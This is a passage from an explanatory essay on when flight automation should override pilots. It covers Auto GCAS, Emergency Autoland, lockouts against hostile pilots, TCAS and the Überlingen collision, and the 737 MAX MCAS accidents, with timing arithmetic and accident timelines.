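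The evidence for the change is one engineer's account of one test program, but the arithmetic supports it. The rule does not help a disoriented pilot who is convinced the controller is wrong and presses the paddle. The F-16's designers added a control that lets pilots who realise they are disoriented start the same kind of recovery manually.

### The record since 2014

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count of pilots is higher because some F-16s carry two people. Before the Air Force installed the system, Fabara reported a projection that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining service life, so it has already saved more lives than expected. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory,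 said then that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carry it. These collisions had accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and three-quarters of pilot deaths.

These are strong results, and an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system. But a count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the pull-ups that were unnecessary. The program has had incomplete data before. When Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, the study he received listed accidents but not flying hours. He obtained the hours himself, and the resulting accident rates helped persuade the Air Force to install a system that had worked since the early 1990s.

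Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. If those were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 560, since the upper 95% bound is roughly 3/*N* when there are no failures in *N* trials. However, test pilots set up these emergencies deliberately, over terrain they knew.

### Measuring the margin in seconds

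A light aircraft's autopilot normally commands less than 2 g, so it has to begin a recovery earlier than an F-16 does. To decide how much earlier, LeClair and colleagues measure the margin in time. "Time Safety Margin" is the time that remains, at a given point in a descent, for someone to notice the danger and start a recovery that just clears the ground. Strictly, it is a figure from the planning of a flight, while "available reaction time" is what remains under the actual conditions, but they use the two terms interchangeably. In a steady descent, the margin is

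*T* = (*h* − *r*)/*s*,

where *h* is the height above the ground, *r* is the height that the recovery uses up and *s* is the rate of descent.

Air Force flight testers treat a margin above 8 seconds as routine. They rate the risk as medium below 4 seconds and high below 2.5 seconds, and they take high risk to mean a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of hitting the ground. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system that they trust. The 0.3-second override would use up a fifth of a 1.5-second margin.

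These thresholds come from experience, and LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the probabilities statistically. The thresholds also apply to alert test crews who expect the manoeuvre. From a small number of test flights, LeClair and colleagues judge that the controller can acceptably step in with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civilian pilot is unaware and disoriented.

Measuring in seconds also shows why existing terrain warnings annoy pilots. Under the US standard for light aircraft in cruise, the warning must come early enough for the pilot to react in three seconds and still clear the terrain by 200 feet. At a descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute (33 feet per second), the warning must therefore sound by 317 feet. The pilot's reaction uses 100 feet, the pull-up uses 17, and the remaining 200 feet are worth 6 seconds. At 250 feet per minute, the same 200 feet are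 worth 48 seconds. The standard also allows a manufacturer to warn much earlier than it requires:

| Descent rate in cruise | Earliest permitted warning | Latest permitted warning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 feet per minute | 137 seconds left | 51 seconds left |
| 500 feet per minute | 77 seconds left | 27 seconds left |
| 2,000 feet per minute | 31.5 seconds left | 9 seconds left |
| 4,000 feet per minute | 23.5 seconds left | 6 seconds left |

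A pilot in a gentle descent can get an urgent warning more than two minutes before needing to act, and will learn to ignore the next one. In the team's flights, test pilots called some automatic activations a nuisance even though every one met the standard's rule against unnecessary alerts.

An automatic recovery does not have to allow three seconds for the pilot to react, so it can start later than a warning and cause fewer nuisance activations.

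### A version for light aircraft

The civil design that LeClair and colleagues propose follows the same sequence as the F-16's, but differs in the escape maneuver and in how the sequence ends. Since the autopilot cannot pull hard, the computer compares several escape paths, including turns. An aircraft too low to climb over a ridge may still have room to turn away from it. The first flight tests suggested that a light aircraft needs much less g than engineers had thought when it can use these extra paths.

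The controller sends its commands through an ordinary certified autopilot, which applies its own limits to them. If the collision software fails, the autopilot might fly a needless climbing turn, but it will not abruptly move the controls as far as they can go. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time, probably with the usual button. The visual warning then stays on while the terrain remains a threat, in case the pilot disconnected by mistake.

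On the F-16 and F-35, the autopilot disengages at the end of a recovery because a fighter pilot wants to continue the mission. A private pilot who has nearly hit a mountain may still be disoriented, so LeClair and colleagues recommend that the aircraft keep climbing on its final heading until the pilot takes over. They advise against levelling off because it could send the aircraft back towards the same high ground.

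Blackbird Aerospace, the company that wrote the report, tested such a system on a research aircraft, using NASA software and a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle. In 53 sorties and 61.3 flight hours, the system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

The flights show that the idea works with equipment that private owners can buy, but 61 hours are far too few to establish a failure rate. It would take about 3,000 hours without a failure to show that the rate was below one in 1,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues accept this, and propose running large numbers of randomised computer simulations to find rare failures. Their report does not represent FAA policy.

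### How much harm a rescue system may cause

Any controller that can pull an aircraft away from a hill could also, with bad data, steer one into it. LeClair and colleagues weigh these effects with a "risk ratio", which they borrow from TCAS, the system that tells airliners how to avoid each other:

risk ratio = (risk of collision with the system) / (risk of collision without it).

The numerator counts collisions the system was not designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. If 8 of these accidents fall outside its design, it fails to prevent 4 more, and it causes 3 new ones, the ratio is (8 + 4 + 3)/100 = 0.15. A ratio below 1 means fewer collisions overall.

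On this reasoning a rescue system can be far from perfect. Ordinary certification assumes that the flight was safe before the equipment failed. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is already likely, so LeClair and colleagues argue that it needs only to fail less often than an average pilot would from the same point. They suggest a limit of 1 failure in 1,000. (They apply this figure both to each flight hour and to each recovery, which are very different requirements.)

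The limit is stricter for collisions that the system might cause, because the victims would have been in no danger without it. An erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision may happen at most once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. A nuisance activation in cruise over mountains, at 1,000 feet or more, may happen once in 1,000 hours.

The limits on erroneous activations seem high compared with the accident rate. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 flight hours in the 2019 financial year. If every erroneous activation that the en-route limit allows ended in a fatal crash, that rate would roughly double. The proposal is safe only if pilots recognise nearly all of these activations and disconnect the system in time. LeClair and colleagues think pilots would probably do so in clear daylight. In cloud, where pilots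 most need the system, they would have to compare several instruments before deciding whether the controller was wrong. To reduce the danger, the researchers also propose that the controller suppress most activations near airports.

### Emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS acts on where the aircraft is going and needs no information about the pilot. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for small aircraft, acts when conditions suggest that the pilot can no longer fly. It takes complete control, picks an airport, contacts air traffic controllers and lands. According to an opinion article in Mint, the FAA has certified the system and more than 2,000 aircraft now carry it. LeClair and colleagues cite Autoland as a precedent because regulators considered how likely a crash would be without it and relaxed their usual requirements for backup equipment.

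Autoland's first real emergency came in December 2025, and both pilots were conscious. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* describes the flight, on which two pilots were moving an empty Beechcraft King Air between airports when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Autoland engaged by itself because of the dangerous conditions. The pilots had put on their oxygen masks and could have disengaged the system, but they did not know the full extent of the problem, so they left it on and stayed ready to take over while it landed the aircraft.

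It is hard to say whether this was a nuisance activation. The system worked as designed, and the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. But thin air impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, and people who lack oxygen often feel perfectly well. If the controller waited for the pilots to ask for help, they might become unable to ask. An unnecessary landing does little harm compared with an accident like that of Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, when the crew lost consciousness in an unpressurised cabin and the airliner flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel.

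Autoland also gives pilots more time to intervene. Descent and landing take many minutes, so the pilots can watch what the system is doing and take back control if they dislike it. On the King Air, a few seconds of hesitation or even a mistaken override would have done little harm at altitude. In an F-16 recovery, a delay of 0.3 seconds can be too long. Preserving the pilots' full right to cancel was therefore riskier in the F-16 than on the King Air, and this difference depends more on the time available than on how much anyone trusts the automation.

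### Shutting out a hostile pilot

Both systems let the pilot switch them off, which assumes that the pilot wants to survive. That assumption appears to have failed at the end of September 2026, on a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Israeli officials said that the co-pilot stabbed the captain and appeared to try to crash the aircraft before passengers overpowered him, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Foiled flydubai attack clouds regional airline revival* (2026). Euronews' *FlyDubai co-pilot attacked captain with axe in “terrorist” act* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates later said he had used an axe in a "terrorist" act. According to Mint, the injured captain unlocked the cockpit door, which let the passengers in. The aircraft landed safely.

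A controller that could lock out such a pilot would not always have to detect his motives. If the pilot could not cancel an Auto GCAS recovery with the paddle switch or by pushing hard on the stick, the system would usually keep the aircraft from hitting a hillside, whether he was flying at it by mistake or on purpose. Airports are a harder case, because every landing is a descent towards the ground. Pavithran (2026), in *flydubai incident*, reports that investigators in the Emirates allege a plot to target Ben Gurion Airport. An aircraft flying there to crash could look much like one flying there to land, and the civil version of Auto GCAS would suppress most of its activations near an airport.

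Another possibility is to take the controls away from everyone on board. Mint describes Boeing's 2006 patent for an "uninterruptible autopilot", which would detect a security breach, cut off the pilots' control and pass it to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Nobody has put it into service. A link that lets someone fly an airliner against its crew's wishes would be a target for hackers, and a software fault could take control from a crew that had done nothing wrong.

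Such a system would also have to disable switches that honest pilots may need. The crew of the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao stopped a false nose-down command by switching off a data unit. A hostile pilot could use the same switches to defeat a controller, but if a lockout had disabled them, the Lufthansa crew would have had no way to stop the command.

The rarity of hostile pilots makes this trade-off worse. Suppose a pilot tries to crash one flight in 100 million, and a lockout would stop every attempt. If one false lockout in ten led to an equally deadly crash, the system would prevent more deaths than it caused only if false lockouts happened on fewer than one flight in 10 million. For a one-hour flight, that is 100 times stricter than the limit LeClair and colleagues propose for dangerous erroneous activations en route, and that limit assumes the pilot can disconnect the controller.

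A less drastic option is to require both pilots to agree before either can switch off a ground-avoidance system. That would stop a lone attacker from disabling it, but it would also prevent a pilot whose colleague had collapsed from cancelling a mistaken activation.

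## Collision avoidance commands and air traffic control

Unlike a hillside, another aircraft can also maneuver, so two crews can both react quickly and still collide if they choose the same direction. On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, called ACAS in international rules) prevents this by giving the two aircraft opposite directions. TCAS normally has no connection to the controls, so the pilots have to carry out its commands, and an air traffic controller may already have told them to do the opposite.

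### From distance to time

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the range *r*, and successive ranges give the closing speed *c*. Dividing one by the other gives the time to closest approach, known as tau:

τ = *r*/*c*.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on the Überlingen collision, gives the TCAS thresholds above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend, if it also predicts too little vertical distance between the aircraft.

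Two aircraft closing at 800 knots cover 800/3,600 ≈ 0.222 nautical miles each second. The resolution advisory therefore comes at

0.222 × 35 ≈ 7.8 nautical miles,

and the traffic advisory at about 10.7. At 400 knots these distances halve, but the crews have the same time to respond.

A time threshold alone can trigger an alert too late when aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, aircraft 35 seconds from meeting are only 360 metres apart, so TCAS also uses a minimum distance. For traffic advisories, the FAA gives this distance as 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles and the time threshold as 20 to 48 seconds. TCAS withholds the resolution advisory if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

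Air traffic controllers measure their margin in distance. In the Zurich airspace where the Überlingen aircraft met, they normally had to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The 5-mile minimum is less than the 7.8-mile TCAS margin in the example, but a controller has to act early enough that the aircraft never break the minimum. An airliner at cruising height usually takes about a minute to descend 1,000 feet, so the controller must give the instruction more than a minute before the aircraft reach the 5-mile point. A late instruction may reach the cockpit at the same moment as a TCAS command.

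### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both.

One air traffic controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen and cut the direct telephone lines. The minimum horizontal separation was 7 miles that night because the radar was running in a backup mode. Air traffic controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to phone him. To keep the aircraft properly separated, he had to order a descent by 21:33:49 (UTC), but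 he was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen and gave the order exactly one minute late.

| Time | Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; the co-pilot has left his seat |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | Level flight |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
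| 21:34:58 | 34 | Starting to descend | The captain disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | A co-pilot with no duties on the flight points out the climb command; the instructor answers that the air traffic controller is guiding them down | Starting to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The air traffic controller repeats the order and the instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | Descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the captain complies |
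| 21:35:19 | 13 | Descending | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the air traffic controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the co-pilot points it out again | Descending at about 2,400 feet per minute |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Neither TCAS unit showed any sign of a fault. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower when the advisories came, so TCAS sent it down and the Tupolev up, which kept their paths from crossing. A EUROCONTROL simulation showed that the first pair of commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. (EUROCONTROL is the European air traffic management organisation.)

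The air traffic controller's first instruction to descend took almost eight seconds to speak and ended just as the TCAS climb command sounded. By then the Tupolev was already starting down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. His second instruction cut off the crew's discussion of the two commands and seemed to confirm that they were right to descend.

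The air traffic controller had worse information than either TCAS unit. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right at 36,000 feet. It was actually ahead to their left and had already descended below that altitude. His screen did not show TCAS commands, so he knew of them only if a pilot reported them. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls at first and then found the frequency busy, so his crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory. By then the controller considered the problem solved and had turned back to the Airbus.

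### What the rules and manuals said

The Tupolev crew's flight manual gave some support both for following the controller and for following TCAS. It described air traffic control instructions, along with the crew's own lookout, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Its table of responses listed the climb as a recommendation. It also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command, but did not address what to do when a controller had ordered such a manoeuvre.

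International rules also left unclear whether pilots should follow a TCAS advisory or a conflicting instruction from a controller. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards, let pilots exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in a volume of mostly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that air traffic control came first. European guidance from 1998 told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but the guidance had no legal force for either aircraft.

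The Boeing crew had a clearer manual, which told them never to manoeuvre against an advisory, and they had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the Tupolev pilots had never practised with it in a simulator. Their airline said they had never received a real advisory either. The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the collision and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause.

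### The warning from Japan

Almost the same thing had happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 676 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu, south-west of Tokyo. An air traffic controller told one of them, a Boeing 747 that was climbing, to descend. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), TCAS then commanded a climb, but the captain continued to descend. The other aircraft, a DC-10, followed its own TCAS command to descend.

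Fullbrook (2002) reported that a 747 and another aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. Violent last-second manoeuvring injured 100 people on the 747, most of them passengers. The pilots could see each other (FlightGlobal, 2001), but this did not resolve the conflict. The Japanese investigators wanted ICAO to give TCAS commands precedence over air traffic control instructions, but the Überlingen collision had already happened by the time Fullbrook reported this.

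### Follow the advisory, even against air traffic control

Three months after the Überlingen accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. ICAO's procedures now require this. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the air traffic controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew report that they are returning to their clearance. Written procedures already required this of controllers before the accident.

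The case for putting TCAS first rests on timing and coordination, not on computers having better judgement than people. TCAS updates its estimate every second, while the air traffic controller was using a picture up to 12 seconds old. More importantly, the two TCAS units coordinate their advisories to send the aircraft in opposite directions, and an air traffic controller who does not know about the advisories cannot account for this.

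The designers assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at about a quarter of a g to 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 36 seconds left, as at Überlingen, the aircraft would then move vertically by

25 × 31 − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 740 feet,

where 8 feet per second squared is the quarter of a g. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass nearly 1,500 feet apart. If only one complies and the other stays level, they are still about 740 feet apart. But if the second crew moves in the same direction at the same rate, the first crew's obedience gains nothing. The Boeing's crew did what the rule now requires, and it did not save them.

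A crew can therefore follow TCAS with confidence only if it expects the other crew to do the same. If each airline or country had its own rule about whether TCAS or the controller takes priority, pilots would have no reason to expect this. The BFU therefore asked for uniform wording worldwide and for inspections to check that everyone applies it.

### Reversing a command that has failed

TCAS has a remedy for a crew that goes the wrong way. It can reverse both advisories, so that the obedient aircraft moves away from the disobedient one. In effect it accepts the mistake and plans around it. The version on both Überlingen aircraft, 7.0, could reverse only under four conditions:

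- The new direction had to produce a larger predicted separation than the old one, and one of more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

These conditions were meant to prevent repeated reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen, however, the Boeing and the Tupolev descended at similar rates and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in altitude. TCAS kept commanding the Boeing to descend.

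Before the Überlingen accident, engineers had designed a modification to TCAS for this kind of vertical chase. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with the modification, TCAS reversed its advisories, and the aircraft passed safely as long as the Boeing's crew obeyed the new command. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II version 7.1* describes that later version's improved reversal logic for vertical chases.

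Version 7.1 also replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old command always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but its wording did not make that clear. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) refers to numerous cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead, and attributes the lack of accidents to chance alone. These pilots were trying to obey, so a stricter rule would not have helped them.

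### How well pilots comply

Pilots have often not complied fully with TCAS advisories. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory analysed radar recordings from the Boston area in the 2000s and found that only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and relied on their own judgment, and most encounters that trigger an advisory would not end in a collision anyway. The figures come from one busy area and may not apply to pilots elsewhere or today.

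The conflict with air traffic control recurred after the rule changed. Squawk7777 (2013), a pilots' forum user, reposted a summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011. One crew initially followed TCAS but then returned to following air traffic control's instructions. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus introduced this on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. TCAS then acts as an automated controller, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Automating the response avoids pilot hesitation, manoeuvres in the wrong direction, and the need to choose between TCAS and the air traffic controller. However, the autopilot could have flown the Tupolev's climb only if the crew had left it engaged, and they had switched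 off its pitch control to begin the descent that the air traffic controller wanted.

### ACAS X and the price of a needless alert

TCAS compares its predictions with fixed thresholds that engineers have tuned by hand over many years. Its successor, ACAS X, which the FAA developed with Lincoln Laboratory, starts from a list of costs. A near-collision has a very high cost, an alert has a small one, and reversing or strengthening an alert adds more. (Formulas for expected loss work in a similar way.)

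Computers on the ground then work backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of height difference, climb rates and time remaining, they calculate the expected penalty for each possible command, including no command, allowing for uncertainty about what both aircraft will do next. The aircraft carries the results as a large table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, looks it up in the table and chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty.

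ACAS X's designers can trade nuisance alerts against late ones by changing the penalty assigned to an alert. In its developers' simulations, ACAS X reduced both collisions and alerts compared with TCAS. Those results depend on how well the simulated pilots and traffic match real ones. ACAS X's large lookup table is also harder for a person to check than a threshold of 35 seconds.

A needless command also does less harm when people have time to reject it. In *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, Hunt, Homola and colleagues simulated US airspace with twice the usual traffic. Automation on the ground resolved the conflicts, but air traffic controllers could block it from sending commands to an aircraft. In the two sectors where they used this veto most, they used it in 40 conflicts, and in 19 of those they waited because they appeared to have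 recognised a false alert. Only three of the 40 conflicts had less than two minutes left. The experiment had just five main participants, but it suggests that a human veto can work well when there are minutes left to act. TCAS issues its command with only about half a minute left, and the crew cannot see what the other crew will do.

### When a pilot may depart from an advisory

A pilot may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, a ground-proximity warning takes priority over a TCAS command. The crew may also be unable to comply because the aircraft cannot climb fast enough, a limitation that the Flight Safety Foundation lists among the topics of TCAS training. Even then, the BFU recommends that they never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

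Seeing the other aircraft is a more doubtful reason to ignore an advisory. In 2002, German rules allowed this if pilots could identify the other aircraft and see that they didn't need to change path, and US guidance made a similar exception. The exception could avoid an unnecessary manoeuvre in clear daylight, but the collision happened at night. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing's lights from about 10 nautical miles away, and the navigator still thought it would pass below them. The BFU judged that nobody could reliably estimate another aircraft's height and direction on such a dark night. Pilots may also see one aircraft while TCAS is reacting to another.

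### Close to the ground

TCAS stops issuing commands at low height because a descent could fly the aircraft into the ground. Many commands would also be unnecessary near airports, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other. Below 1,450 feet, the system on the Tupolev would not command a faster descent. It issued no resolution advisories below 900 feet while descending or 1,100 feet while climbing, though spoken traffic warnings continued to a lower height.

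On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, at about 300 feet. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew heard a traffic advisory roughly 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for TCAS to command a climb. The helicopter's crew had told the air traffic controller that they could see the traffic and would keep clear of it.

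The NTSB's preliminary findings show why designers worry about needless alerts in such places. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, about 13 times a day. If each encounter had produced a command to climb, pilots would have abandoned many landings to avoid helicopters that posed no threat. But 85 were much closer, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and the FAA had not acted on the pattern.

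In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route too close to the approach path and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. Its recommendations included ADS-B In equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and gives spoken alerts. The NTSB estimated that such alerts would have given the jet's crew 59 seconds' warning and the helicopter's crew 48. It also recommended a move to ACAS X and a study of whether advisories could work safely at lower heights. At 300 feet, an advisory would in practice have to be a command to climb, since there is no room to descend.

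## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved part of the tail by itself, whereas a TCAS command has no effect until a pilot or autopilot carries it out. If MCAS was wrong, the pilots had to stop it. False data activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

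### What MCAS did to the tail

A 737's tail has two kinds of surface that pitch the nose up or down. The pilot's column moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps along the rear edge of the larger horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser itself tilts slowly to take the load off the column. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabiliser is badly out of position, the pilots have to keep pushing or pulling on the column to counteract it, and beyond some point the elevators are not powerful enough to do so.

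Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft approached a stall or manoeuvred hard. A light column makes it easier to pull too far. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack, so that the pilot had to pull harder. Its purpose was similar to that of the soft limits on Boeing's 777.

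MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted. It took its angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. A single command could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds.

At higher speeds MCAS commanded smaller stabiliser movements, because the same movement has more effect. The pilots could interrupt a command with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS began a new command five seconds later. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, and the original design did not limit the total movement.

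The pilots' switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. On Lion Air 610, eight seconds of the captain's trimming moved it by 1.6 units (one unit is about one degree), or about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, undoing a full 2.5-degree MCAS command takes 12.5 seconds. A pilot who trims for only three seconds recovers 0.6 degrees and leaves 1.9 uncorrected. After two such cycles, which take little more than half a minute, the stabiliser is 3.8 degrees out of place.

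### The crew who stopped it

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the aircraft that crashed the next morning. An earlier repair had left the replacement badly calibrated. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the engineer used an alternative check because he did not have the recommended test equipment, and he did not record the readings.

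That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta, a flight described in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down and the crew trimmed it back up. They noticed the pattern, and the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

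The captain had in effect tested his diagnosis by switching the motor back on, but the next crew did not benefit from the test. The flight log mentioned a pressure warning light and speed and altitude readings that disagreed. It left out the continuous stick shaker and the crew's use of the runaway stabiliser checklist, according to the Indonesian findings as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the air-data system, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft.

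### Lion Air 610

The stick shaker began as the nose lifted off the runway at Jakarta on 29 October. Within 40 seconds the crew also received a take-off configuration warning and messages that their two speed displays disagreed with each other, as did their two altimeters. The first officer asked the air traffic controller how high the plane was.

When the flaps were fully up, MCAS ran for ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and began trimming up, 11 seconds after the movement started. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but the cockpit recording gives no sign that either pilot linked the flaps to the stabiliser movement. Two and a half minutes later the flaps were up again, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed at once.

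Over the next five minutes or so the captain countered one command after another, usually with three to seven seconds of trim, and kept the recorded position mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units. The first officer was meanwhile reading through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find, and answering air traffic controllers who kept giving new headings. The captain then asked him to take over. The KNKT's timeline shows how quickly the balance shifted, starting from 5.4 units:

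| Local time | Stabiliser commands | Position afterwards | Pull on the first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS down for 8 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer up for 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS down for 3 seconds, first officer up for 1 | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 06:31:19 | First officer up for 4 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS down for 8 seconds, first officer up for 2 | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
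| 06:31:43 | MCAS down for 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

In those 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for eight. No single MCAS command was larger than those the captain had been cancelling. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the flight data recording ended eight seconds later.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

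Before the second accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed crews to use the cut-out switches and leave them in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. As on Lion Air 610, the captain's stick shaker activated and the left and right speed and altitude readings differed. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began trimming it back up about three seconds after MCAS stopped, but reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switch, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed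 the cut-out switches and used them.

The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where it was and disconnected the pilots' electric trim. To bring the nose up, the crew had to turn a wheel beside their seats, which moves the stabiliser through cables and a screw, but they could not turn it far enough.

The wheel was hard to turn because the pilots were also pulling on the column. With the stabiliser tilted nose-down, they held the nose up by raising the elevators, and the air pressing on the raised elevators loaded the screw against the direction they needed to turn it. That load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so for the same deflections it is

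(340/250)² ≈ 1.85

times as great at 340 knots as at 250. The engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating past 340 knots, its maximum operating speed. A crew can ease the load by relaxing the column and turning the wheel while the nose drops, but that costs height, and they had little to spare.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) includes trials of the wheel in a simulator and on a test rig. The FAA also had Boeing measure the forces on the wheel, and accepted that the design met the rules up to maximum operating speed. That finding is of little use for judging flight 302, which was flying faster than that.

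About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which implies that the crew had reconnected the motor. They were probably trying to regain electric trim, but reconnecting the motor also re-enabled MCAS, and five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down for the last time.

### The right to override and the ability to do it

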